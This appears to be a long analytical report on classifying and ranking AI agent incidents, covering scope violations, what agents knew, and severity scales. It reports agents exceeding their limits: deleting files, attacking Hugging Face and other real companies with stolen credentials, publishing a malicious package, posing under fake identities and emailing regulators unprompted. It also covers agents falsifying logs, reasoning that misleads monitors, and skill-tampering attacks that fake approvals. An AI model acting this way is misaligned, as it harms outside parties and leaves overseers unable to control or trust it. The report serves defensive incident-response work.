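The benchmark offers less support for the idea that people agree on where unstated limits lie. Somebody had already judged its 44 original cases to be violations, so clear cases are probably overrepresented. Two reviewers agreed on 33 of 35 decisions about whether to keep a task or fix it, but they were checking limits the researchers had set rather than setting their own.

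In one published case, a user asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the request. The model judge found that it did not, because the contract forbade sending the full export of the user's records, a much larger disclosure.

### When an attacker supplies the wider scope

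A written statement about scope is only as good as the authority of whoever wrote it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, tested what happens when an attacker tampers with a skill, a reusable package of instructions and files that prepares an agent for a type of task, or with the files around it. The user's request is always harmless. Of the benchmark's 155 cases, 25 concern scope and authorisation. The rates below combine the published results for nine pairings of a coding agent with a model:

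| What the attacker tries to do | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broaden the plan or remove safeguards | 5 | 84% |
| Fake an approval or authority | 6 | 50% |
| Get the agent to request or use credentials or secrets | 5 | 42% |
| Prompt a transaction or other outside action | 5 | 38% |
| Prompt a destructive or sensitive action | 4 | 28% |

The average was 49.3%, the second highest of the benchmark's six risk areas. Individual pairings ranged from 16% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to 72% for Kimi Code CLI with Kimi-K2.5. In one successful attack, the user wanted a web page with stock charts. The altered skill presented a file of secrets as export information, and the agent put a username and password into the page.

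The categories are small, but the gap between the first and last rows is large. Agents were much more likely to accept a broader plan than an order to destroy something, perhaps because a broader plan looks like ordinary work. This matters for problems like AISI's, where the agent also has to notice that its plan has grown beyond the request.

Jin and colleagues built every case around an attack and used mostly older models, so their rates, including the 49.3%, are not comparable with AuthorizationBench's 19.2% and do not show that attackers are a bigger cause of scope violations than ordinary pressure. Their results do show that responders should check who wrote an apparent approval before they accept it as authorisation.

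### The agent that reported its company

Anthropic's Claude 4 system card describes a case that divides people even when they know all the facts. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 managed information for a pharmaceutical company. A user asked it a simple, loosely related question, and while answering, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, with copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica.

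The system prompt had told the agent to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience, even when that conflicted with routine procedures or expectations. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions with subtler prompts. It says such whistleblowing is perhaps appropriate in principle, but warns that an agent could act on incomplete or misleading information.

If only written limits count, the agent's emails were in scope, because it had an email tool, nobody had banned outside recipients, and the prompt encouraged it to depart from normal procedure.

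The answer under the reasonable-principal rule depends on who the principal is. The executives in the simulation would certainly have refused. But a reasonable company would not have planned the fraud, and its board might have wanted the regulator to know. Even that board would probably have wanted a person to check the evidence first, and it would have had less reason to approve sending a copy to ProPublica, since a journalist has no power to stop the drug application.

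The emails would be out of scope on any ordinary reading of the request if the prompt had not told the agent to act boldly. Because it did, the answer depends on whether a general invitation to follow one's conscience covers sending confidential records outside the company. It probably does not, because people who write such a prompt are unlikely to have this in mind, although someone entitled to set the agent's scope did choose those words. Even if the emails were out of scope, sending them was not necessarily wrong, since an employee can also exceed their authority for a good reason. A responder should therefore record the moral judgement separately.

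### Five questions for responders

Neither rule is enough alone, but responders can use written limits where they exist and turn to the principal's likely wishes only for what remains. They can ask these questions in order and stop at the first that gives an answer:

1. Did the action need the consent of an outside person or organisation that had not given it? If so, it is out of scope, whatever the principal wanted.
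2. Did it break a limit that software enforced or that someone entitled to set the agent's scope had stated? If so, it is out of scope, unless records from before the run show that the limit was a mistake.
3. Had someone with that authority agreed to this kind of action beforehand? If so, it is in scope. An approval that the agent found in a file or on a web page counts only if it really came from such a person.
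4. Was it an ordinary step that the task required? If so, it is in scope.
5. If the agent had described the action first, would the principal have refused it or wanted to make the decision? Two people who know the request but not the outcome should answer separately. If both say yes, it is out of scope. If both say no, it is in scope. If they disagree, the responder should record the limit as unclear.

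An on-call engineer can often answer the first three questions from the logs and settings. The fifth can wait for the review, but the engineer should pause the agent in the meantime if it could repeat the action. Withholding the outcome from the two reviewers reduces hindsight bias. The question includes decisions the principal would have wanted to make, because a user may be happy to own a dozen eggs and still object that an agent bought them without asking.

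| Case | Settled by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake identities in AISI's tests | Question 1 | Out of scope |
| Replit deletion during the freeze | Question 2 | Out of scope |
| Use of AISI's mislabelled entry point | Question 3 | In scope |
| Operator buys eggs | Question 5 | Out of scope |
| Codex deletes a home directory | Question 5 | Out of scope |
| Extra details sent with performance dates | Question 5 | Possibly unclear |
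| Emails to regulators and ProPublica | None | Undecided |

The whistleblowing case remains undecided because people can disagree about what the prompt authorised (question 3) and whose wishes count (question 5). The same difficulty arises when two people with equal authority give conflicting instructions. Different teams will classify unrequested code clean-ups differently, which is reasonable if their habits differ, but it means they can't compare their totals. It is also uncertain whether GPT-5.6 Sol's sign-ups for outside services were out of scope, because that depends on what the services' terms allowed and how broadly AISI meant its permission to find tools.

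None of the five questions is about what the agent believed. Mythos 5 apparently mistook two unrelated developers for part of AISI's exercise, but its attempt to deceive them is still out of scope under question 1.

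## Whether what the agent knew should change the classification

An agent can act out of scope without knowing it. Once responders have established that a violation occurred, they still have to decide whether the agent's ignorance should change how they classify it.

What the agent knew does not affect the duty to report under the draft rules of SAFE, the security industry's proposed reporting scheme. Axios reports that, under the draft, an agent's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can help explain what happened, but members would still have to report the incident. METR's overreach scale, by contrast, counts only what an agent did knowingly.

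SAFE's rule determines whether other organisations hear about an event, while METR's scale rates the agent's conduct, so the two conflict only if a single label has to serve both purposes. Suppose Mythos 5 sincerely believed the Python registry was a simulation when it published its malicious package there. Anthropic would still have had to report the event under SAFE, because the agent used stolen credentials to get into a real company's systems. METR could still give the case a low score for overreach.

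There are good reasons not to let what the agent knew determine whether an incident is reported. The organisation that ran the agent holds most of the evidence and has an interest in an innocent explanation, which may also be wrong. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew its July claim that its models had believed their targets were simulated, and admitted in an alignment assessment that it had relied on what Claude said it believed. If sincere mistakes had been exempt from reporting, the July claim could have exempted all three incidents.

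What the agent knew matters more to the cause of the incident than to whether it counts as a scope violation, because it helps responders decide what would prevent a repeat. Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misunderstood its limits, but they are less likely to stop one that understood them and carried on. A knowing violation can also justify a higher severity rating.

### Agents that recognised the limit

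Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

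At least one agent declined to take part, calling the attack malicious. Another had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds but kept using its stolen credentials.

A third agent asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the malicious dataset vetoed this as social engineering. It recognised and respected this boundary after crossing a more serious one. Recognising a limit could therefore change what these agents did, but it rarely stopped them from attacking.

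None of them alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

This evidence shows that some agents knew they were out of scope, but it can't establish what all 700 attackers knew, because the searches for awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

AISI found similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, using simulated tools that could not reach real systems. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the task's scope in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway. When the testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, it did this substantially less often. An agent can apparently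 recognise a limit and still treat it as negotiable, and a more explicit instruction may help in such cases.

### Agents that misjudged what was real

In a test, an agent may also be wrong about whether its target is real. Anthropic's three July cases differ on this point.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company. It assumed the company was in scope because it could reach the company's site from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

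The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It noticed that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet, and it wrote that uploading its package to the real registry would not be okay, but it then decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently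 once it was committed to a plan.

The AISI evidence is also mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers it found there as part of the test. Both beliefs could be true, since a tester could set up accounts for an exercise on the real GitHub. But if the site was real, its users might be real too, and the agent should have checked before trying to deceive them. AISI says it is not yet certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

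### How investigators infer what an agent knew

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought. Anthropic combined it with three other methods:

| Method | What investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compare what the model wrote with what it did next | Models don't write down everything that influences them |
| Follow-up questions | Cut the transcript at a chosen point and ask the model about its situation | The answers depend on the wording |
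| Edited reruns | Change the evidence in the transcript and see whether the model acts differently | The rerun never matches the original conditions exactly |
| Interpretability | Translate the model's internal activity into words | The tools can produce false explanations |

Mythos 5's answers to the follow-up questions varied with when and how Anthropic asked them. The model acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to uploading the package, but the rate was near zero by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% without that description.

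Just before the model settled on its plan in the edited reruns, Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour did not change significantly. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic trusts the model's reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But Anthropic's July mistake came from relying on the reasoning, and edited reruns revealed something the model's own account could not. Investigators should use edited reruns whenever they have access to the model.

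Wijk and colleagues could not question or rerun the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their conclusions about what the model's agents knew therefore depend on what the agents wrote at the time.

### The limits of written reasoning

About 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts contain falsified action logs, but the agents did not seem interested in changing their written reasoning. The falsification therefore weakens the evidence of what the agents did more than the evidence of what they knew.

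The AI agents that did much of the reading were unreliable, which is a bigger problem here. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as temporary diagnostics. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second argued that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because the message board had approved the change and, as far as the attacker knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

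Written reasoning can mislead automated monitors in the same way. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of cases or explained the difference, and in other tests the reasoning helped reviewers. Still, a human reviewer should read the actions and form a view before reading the agent's explanation.

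A model can also fail to mention what influenced it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used the hint to answer a question. So if an agent doesn't mention a limit, that is weak evidence that it didn't know about the limit.

An agent may also write that it suspects it is being tested when it is working for a real user. Exame reports that OpenAI found this in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions it analysed, depending on which of six models was used. If such a remark were enough to excuse an agent, some violations against real users would be excused.

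Newer models may leave investigators even less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties they rely on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind it, reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether a website is in scope is much easier than solving these problems, so an agent could probably do it without writing anything. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks in OpenAI's own tests contained no written reasoning.

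### Whether software can "know" something

An incident form can record that an agent "knew" an action was out of scope if the agent had represented that information and used it in deciding what to do. This narrower sense of the word doesn't require the agent to have experienced anything, so it avoids the objection that nobody has shown that language models are conscious.

Investigators already need this sense of the word to explain what agents do. The agents in the Hugging Face attack spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate because they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers would have passed. Those days of work are hard to explain without mentioning the agents' false belief, and the explanation works whether or not the agents were conscious.

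It is hard to decide what an agent knew because it can represent information without using it. In the edited reruns, Mythos 5 took in the evidence well enough to write that its target might be real, then acted much as before. If information counts as knowledge only when it affects the agent's decision, Mythos 5 did not know that its target might be real, and an agent could get a milder classification by ignoring a warning. If representing the information is enough, an agent might count as knowing every limit that appears anywhere in a transcript of millions of tokens. A sentence the agent writes about scope could also imitate how a careful hacker talks without influencing what the agent does next.

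This is a serious objection to using "knew" as a single yes-or-no label. Responders can avoid most of the problem by separately recording whether the agent recognised the fact and whether recognising it changed what the agent did. They would then record that Mythos 5 recognised in the reruns that its target might be real and continued anyway, which is more useful than a verdict on whether it "really" knew.

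### Recording awareness on the form

A classification form should record what the agent knew in a separate field, so that it can't affect the decision to report. The field needs one entry for whether the agent recognised that its action was outside its authorisation, and another for whether it recognised that the systems or people affected were real. These are separate because an agent can be right about one and wrong about the other. Responders should enter "aware", "unaware" or "unknown" for each, with the evidence, the date and any effect on the agent's behaviour.

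"Aware" should require a clear statement in the agent's reasoning from before or during the act, which a person has checked against its actions. Conduct that would make little sense if the agent were unaware, such as disguising a malicious change, can also support this entry. "Unaware" should require more than the agent's statement that everything was simulated. The best evidence is that the agent changes course in a rerun when given the correct information, as Opus 4.7 often did. A model's answers after the event are not enough for either entry.

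At triage, the default entry for what the agent knew should be "unknown". It should stay "unknown" if there is no reasoning from around the time of the act, if the agent altered the relevant part of the record, if the agent's words and behaviour conflict, or if only another AI has read the transcript.

| Case | Recognised that it was out of scope | Recognised that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
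| Hugging Face attackers that wrote about scope | Aware | Aware |
| Other Hugging Face attackers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Unaware | Aware |
| Mythos 5's package on the Python registry | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fake identities in AISI's tests | Unknown | Aware for GitHub, unknown for the developers |
| Codex deletions | Unknown | Not at issue |

An entry of "aware" can raise the severity, because the agent may well cross the same limit again even if someone explains that limit. For "unknown" and "unaware", the severity should be based only on the harm and the agent's access. If missing evidence lowered the rating, developers would benefit from models that write down less of their reasoning.

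OpenAI is probably right that the Codex deletions were an honest mistake, but that is the company's own summary. A responder should see the reasoning from the runs before changing "unknown" to "unaware".

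## How the severity scales rank the same incidents

Teams can agree that an agent acted out of scope, agree on what information it had, and still rank the incident's severity very differently. One team may rank it by the harm the agent did, another by the harm that was likely, and a third by the control the agent got past.

A severity scale based on harm done is the easiest to defend afterwards, because somebody can point to the loss, but it gives a low rank to incidents that people stopped in time. A scale based on likely harm corrects for this, though it requires an engineer to estimate something that didn't happen. The control an agent overcame is often visible in the logs within minutes, but it is a poor guide to the damage.

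### Four events on the same scales

Four events from 2026 show how much an incident's severity ranking depends on the choice of scale: Codex's deletion of nearly all the files on Matt Shumer's Mac, the 27 June alert that OpenAI's staff traced to the message board, the malicious code that a maintainer refused during AISI's tests, and the Hugging Face intrusion.

The scores below are unofficial. They were assigned by applying each scale's written rule to the public facts, and another scorer could reasonably disagree with several of them. The first column gives the highest level of harm that actually occurred, using the thresholds that MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, gave to experts in a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For METR's two axes, "middle" means the agent subverted routine security or monitoring.

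| Event | MIT harm level (1–5) | METR overreach | METR deception | Priority (P0–P3) | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex deletion | 1 or 2; value of the files unknown | No score; no evidence that the agent knew | No score; no concealment reported | P0; a person lost data | Not reportable; no outside system or leak |
| 27 June alert | 1; no loss yet | Probably middle; agents took over the package store | No answer; too little evidence | P1; bypass that could lead to harm | Near miss at most; inside OpenAI's network |
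| Code refused in AISI's tests | 1; no resulting harm found | No answer; unclear what the agent knew | Probably middle; false identities, edited posts | P1; could have done harm | Probably a near miss |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably 2; no public loss figure | Middle; some agents knew it was out of scope | Middle; some falsified logs | P0; harm to an outside company | Reportable |

The low harm level for Hugging Face follows from the thresholds. Property damage and direct financial loss count as level 1 below $10,000, level 2 up to $1 million and level 3 up to $100 million. Investigating an intrusion on 41 production servers almost certainly cost more than $10,000, but if response costs don't count as a direct loss, the intrusion could fall to level 1. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's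 environment and a user's account at another, unnamed service. Losses there would count too, but there are no public figures for them either.

The worst breach of the summer may be rated at the same level as one wiped laptop, partly because levels 2 and 3 each cover a hundredfold range of losses. The scale also has no category for unauthorised access as such. The MIT AI Risk Repository has expanded its tracker from 10 to 13 types of harm, but the additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

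*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the tracker's data with separate direct, indirect and inferred ratings for each of the ten original harms, or 30 ratings per incident. That much detail is useful to a researcher, but it is far too much for someone deciding whether to wake a colleague about an incident.

### Why the order changes

The Codex deletion ranks at least as high as the refused code on harm, because Shumer lost his files and AISI found no victim in its case. It ranks lower on conduct, because Codex apparently made a mistake with a path, whereas the agent in AISI's tests vouched for its own code from a second account.

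Each order suits a different team. A support team with one free engineer should help Shumer first, since he might still recover something. A team deciding whether a model is fit to release should spend more time on the agent with the second account, because the next maintainer may not be as careful.

Microsoft's priority levels rank any confirmed harm as P0, the highest level, so the wiped Mac and the Hugging Face intrusion get the same one-hour response time. A company with many users would need to split P0, or its most urgent queue would fill with deletions that each seriously affect only one person.

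A harm scale gives the 27 June alert its lowest level because nobody had lost anything, even though the intrusion came two weeks later. The alert was not simply the first step of that attack. OpenAI describes the flaw that agents used in July as a separate one, which it had not known about, and by then it had rebuilt the store. Even a perfect repair of the June flaw would therefore have left the July one open. But the agents' behaviour carried over, since they treated a shared service as a way out of their test. A scale based on conduct or controls can register that behaviour in June, while a harm scale can do so only in July.

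Scores also change as investigators learn more. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators found 700 agents, while the earlier belief was that one or two were involved. That correction hardly affects the harm to Hugging Face, but it greatly changes how the agents' conduct is assessed. A severity score should therefore include the date it was assigned.

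### Actual and potential harm

An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database puts harm that "nearly occurred" on the same level as harm that did. For example, "minor" covers limited damage to property, whether it happened or almost happened. On that scale, the refused code would rise to at least "minor" and could be rated as severe as the Codex deletion or more so. CSET's later framework classifies near misses separately from actual harm.

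It is better to record actual and potential harm separately. If both go into one number, readers can't tell whether anyone was hurt, and a company that caught a problem early gets the same score as one that didn't. But a separate field for potential harm only helps if people follow some rule when filling it in. An agent with a working password could in theory do almost anything, so a rank based on what is theoretically possible would be high for every such agent.

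A reasonable limit is to consider only what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, given the access the agent already had and what it was already trying to do. If the maintainer, who was the last safeguard, had accepted the refused code, the project's users could have run malware. In Anthropic's case on the Python registry, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour, which gives some idea of how quickly this could have happened. The number of users who would have run the refused code depends on how popular the project is.

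The same question is harder to answer for 27 June. Agents had administrator control of a server inside OpenAI, and another OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier. Someone who knew both facts could reasonably have listed an attack on an outside company as potential harm. The on-call staff apparently did not know about the administrator control, and may not have known about the internet access. They could have written only that the agents were reaching parts of the network they should not have been in and that nobody knew how far they had got, which is still more informative than "no harm".

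### A study of when to escalate across borders

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, developed rules for a related decision, whether an AI incident needs help from other governments. They reviewed California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and code of practice, and incident rules from fields such as finance, health and nuclear safety. They narrowed 27 candidate factors to eight criteria and arranged them as a flowchart with three outcomes: escalate, alert or no action. They then applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents and variations on them.

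The flowchart first checks that an AI was involved and that the case is in scope. Three conditions lead straight to escalation, with no need for confirmed harm:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- theft of the weights of a model that could significantly help people do harm, if containment is unconfirmed
- a developer's loss of control over an AI system or network of agents

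Otherwise, responders check whether the incident belongs to a pattern, then whether any harm has reached level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale. If not, they ask whether the incident is spreading across borders, whether it has done permanent harm that will affect other countries, and finally whether it was a near miss.

For permanent harm, the study uses a quantity D, the share of the change from the earlier state that nobody can undo. It runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Responders estimate it at four layers: stopping the process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the institutions or public trust it damaged. If the responsible organisation can't regain control, D is 1 at that layer and at every later one. The study relates D to the overall damage as follows:

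I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the cost per affected party, N is the number of affected parties, and Cᵣ is the cost of restoring a working state. Joey Kudish had backups when Codex deleted his files, so D was about 0 and only the recovery cost, Cᵣ, remained.

Responders rarely know D in the first hour, so Gomez and colleagues have them start with D-ceiling, the worst value that the first reports allow, and revise it later. A wiped database would start at 1 and drop once somebody found a working backup. Their reasoning comes from environmental economics, which values keeping options open until better information arrives when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain. Responders may lose some sleep if the rank is too high for an hour, but they can miss their only chance to act if it is too low.

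Five of the ten test incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One alert was for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and could access about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. They reported the flaw and Moltbook fixed it within hours. The study rates the realised harm at level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5, a difference that only the near-miss rule took into account.

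That rule, however, applies only if the averted event was heading for level 4 or 5, which means causing more than $100 million in damage or affecting the personal data of more than a million people. The same failure must also be plausible in other developers' systems or other countries. The code that AISI's agent submitted would probably not meet the first condition unless the project was very widely used. This threshold suits a decision to involve foreign governments, but it would be too high for deciding whether to stop a test.

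The rule on patterns would not have changed the 27 June alert's classification either. Gomez and colleagues combine incidents that share a technical cause and occur within about 30 days of each other. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in late May, which is at the edge of that window. But the flowchart then uses the cluster's total harm, which is zero because neither event caused any.

According to the study, definitions are too weak to support a threshold in three areas: large-scale manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control. The evidence is strongest for the first two. In both test cases in those areas, the harm was plainly serious but didn't reach level 4 in any category, and the study describes the severity test there as "essentially non-functional". Only one test incident concerned loss of control, and it led to an alert. In that incident, the OpenClaw agent published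 an attack on a software maintainer.

The OpenAI events, which happened after the study appeared, show the gap in the loss-of-control definition more clearly. Under the flowchart's wording, control is lost if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in the system, correct it or shut it down. Under the summary's wording, control is lost if an AI has evaded its developer's control. On 27 June, OpenAI could still have stopped the run, so control was not lost under the flowchart's wording. But the agents had taken over one of its servers, so control was arguably lost under the summary's. The same doubt applies to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could have shut its agents down at any time if it had known what they were doing. A definition that included cases where the developer didn't know what its agents were doing would have covered both incidents.

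Gomez and colleagues did not apply their own rules entirely consistently. Their second criterion does not exclude any field of use, yet they discarded a case of military targeting on the grounds that military uses were excluded. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

### Whether scorers agree

If two people score the same incident differently, a one-level gap between two incidents may not reflect a real difference in severity. There is some evidence on how consistently people score incidents with MIT's scale, and very little for the other scales.

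*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the language-model tool behind MIT's tracker. One request to the model summarises an incident and lists the harms, and a second rates their severity. The second request leaves out commentary from the original reports because Mylius found that the commentary led to wrong classifications. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common when the rating depended on a report's wording than when the harm had a number attached.

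People do not agree very well either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, which is usually read as only "fair" agreement. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers agreed more on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56.

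The reviewers then discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, and the researchers compared eight language models' ratings with it. On harm severity, several models matched the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other, which is a low standard. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave the same answer on 94% of repeated runs, averaged over five classification schemes, but this consistency doesn't show that its ratings are correct. Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, still describes a systematic validation as unfinished.

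Agreement is too weak to draw any conclusion from the difference between a 1 for the Codex deletion and a 2 for Hugging Face. The difference between a 2 and a 4 is more reliable.

Kumar and colleagues did not calculate an agreement figure for the Agent Incident Registry because the second person who checked all 487 records could see the first person's labels. They did test how much one disputed label affects the results. In 113 records, it is debatable whether the agent itself acted, a person acted on its output, or the AI was the target. Depending on how those records are labelled, the share of agent actions with realised harm ranges from 27% to 42%. The registry doesn't rank severity, and doing so would probably produce even more disagreement.

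METR uses a Claude model to place incidents within its tiers, but publishes no agreement figure for the model alongside its catalogue. Microsoft's template includes no agreement figure for its priority levels either. SAFE was still a draft in September, so its members had no real reports to disagree about. For causes, the best figure is the 55% agreement between Bouke's coders on whether a task was possible.

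### Recording several axes and choosing one rank

Because each scale measures something real, one proposal is to record several things about every incident instead of choosing one scale. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer, has suggested such a record to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The record's fields include the source of the failure, the type of failure (such as "unauthorized action"), the consequence (such as "avoided harm"), and how long detection took.

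For scope violations, five axes would cover what the competing scales measure: the boundary the agent crossed, its conduct, the actual harm, the potential harm and the cause. Recording these separately would avoid ranking the Codex deletion and the refused code by a single number. If the explanation of an incident changed, as Anthropic's did in August, only the cause and part of the conduct would need editing.

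The objection is that an on-call engineer doesn't need five answers. Microsoft's template allows 15 minutes for triage, and somebody then has to decide whether to stop the agent. Discussing five open questions could easily take a long time and produce no decision.

An incident can be ranked before every axis is complete. The engineer can usually tell from the logs within minutes which boundary was crossed. Some conduct, such as editing a log, is visible right away, and the engineer can mark the rest as unknown. The first estimates of harm will be rough. Finding the cause can take weeks, and Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because responders can rarely determine it at triage. They note that countries must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization, whether natural or deliberate.

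A simple rule can then turn four of the axes into a rank. The responder finds the row that fits on each axis, and the highest row wins:

| Rank | Boundary crossed | Conduct | Actual harm | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent: stop the run and page people | Someone else's systems, accounts or projects | Hid its actions or resisted a shutdown | Serious or still growing | Serious harm to outsiders |
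| High: pause the run and respond within hours | A control inside the organisation | Kept trying to get round a block | Limited, but perhaps permanent | Harm inside the organisation |
| Routine: respond within a day | An instruction or unstated limit only | Nothing further known | None, or already undone | None that the facts support |

If the harm is unknown, the responder uses the worst value that the known facts support, as with D-ceiling. Potential harm covers only what the agent could do with its current access and what it has already tried. Unknown conduct does not change the rank. The cause has no column because it is used later, to decide when the run can safely restart.

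Under this rule, the Hugging Face intrusion is urgent, and so is the refused code, because the agent had targeted a real project and hidden what it was doing. The Codex deletion is high because one user's loss may be permanent. Several reports of the same fault would justify treating them as one growing incident, which would be urgent for OpenAI even though no single user's case was. The 27 June alert is at least high because agents had got around a control inside the company, and it is urgent if the responder knew about the earlier internet access. Either rating would have stopped the evaluation, at least until somebody had read the logs.

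Taking the highest row will produce false alarms. Hacking tests generate port sweeps constantly, and a team that pauses for each one will soon ignore the rule. The team can avoid this by listing the authorised targets before the run starts, so that only activity aimed at something else counts as crossing a boundary. Pausing a test loses a few hours of computing, but pausing an agent that a hospital or bank relies on could itself do harm, so it would be better to restrict that agent to read-only access while people investigate the alert.

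Incidents will also cluster in the top ranks, as these four do. This is tolerable if people lower the ranks as facts come in, and the separate axes still show how two urgent incidents differ.

Nobody has tested this rule on a working response team. A fair trial would give two teams only the evidence available in the first hour of past incidents, including false alarms. It would then compare how the teams ranked the incidents and how many runs they stopped unnecessarily. If the teams agreed no better than MIT's two reviewers did, the table would need simpler rows.
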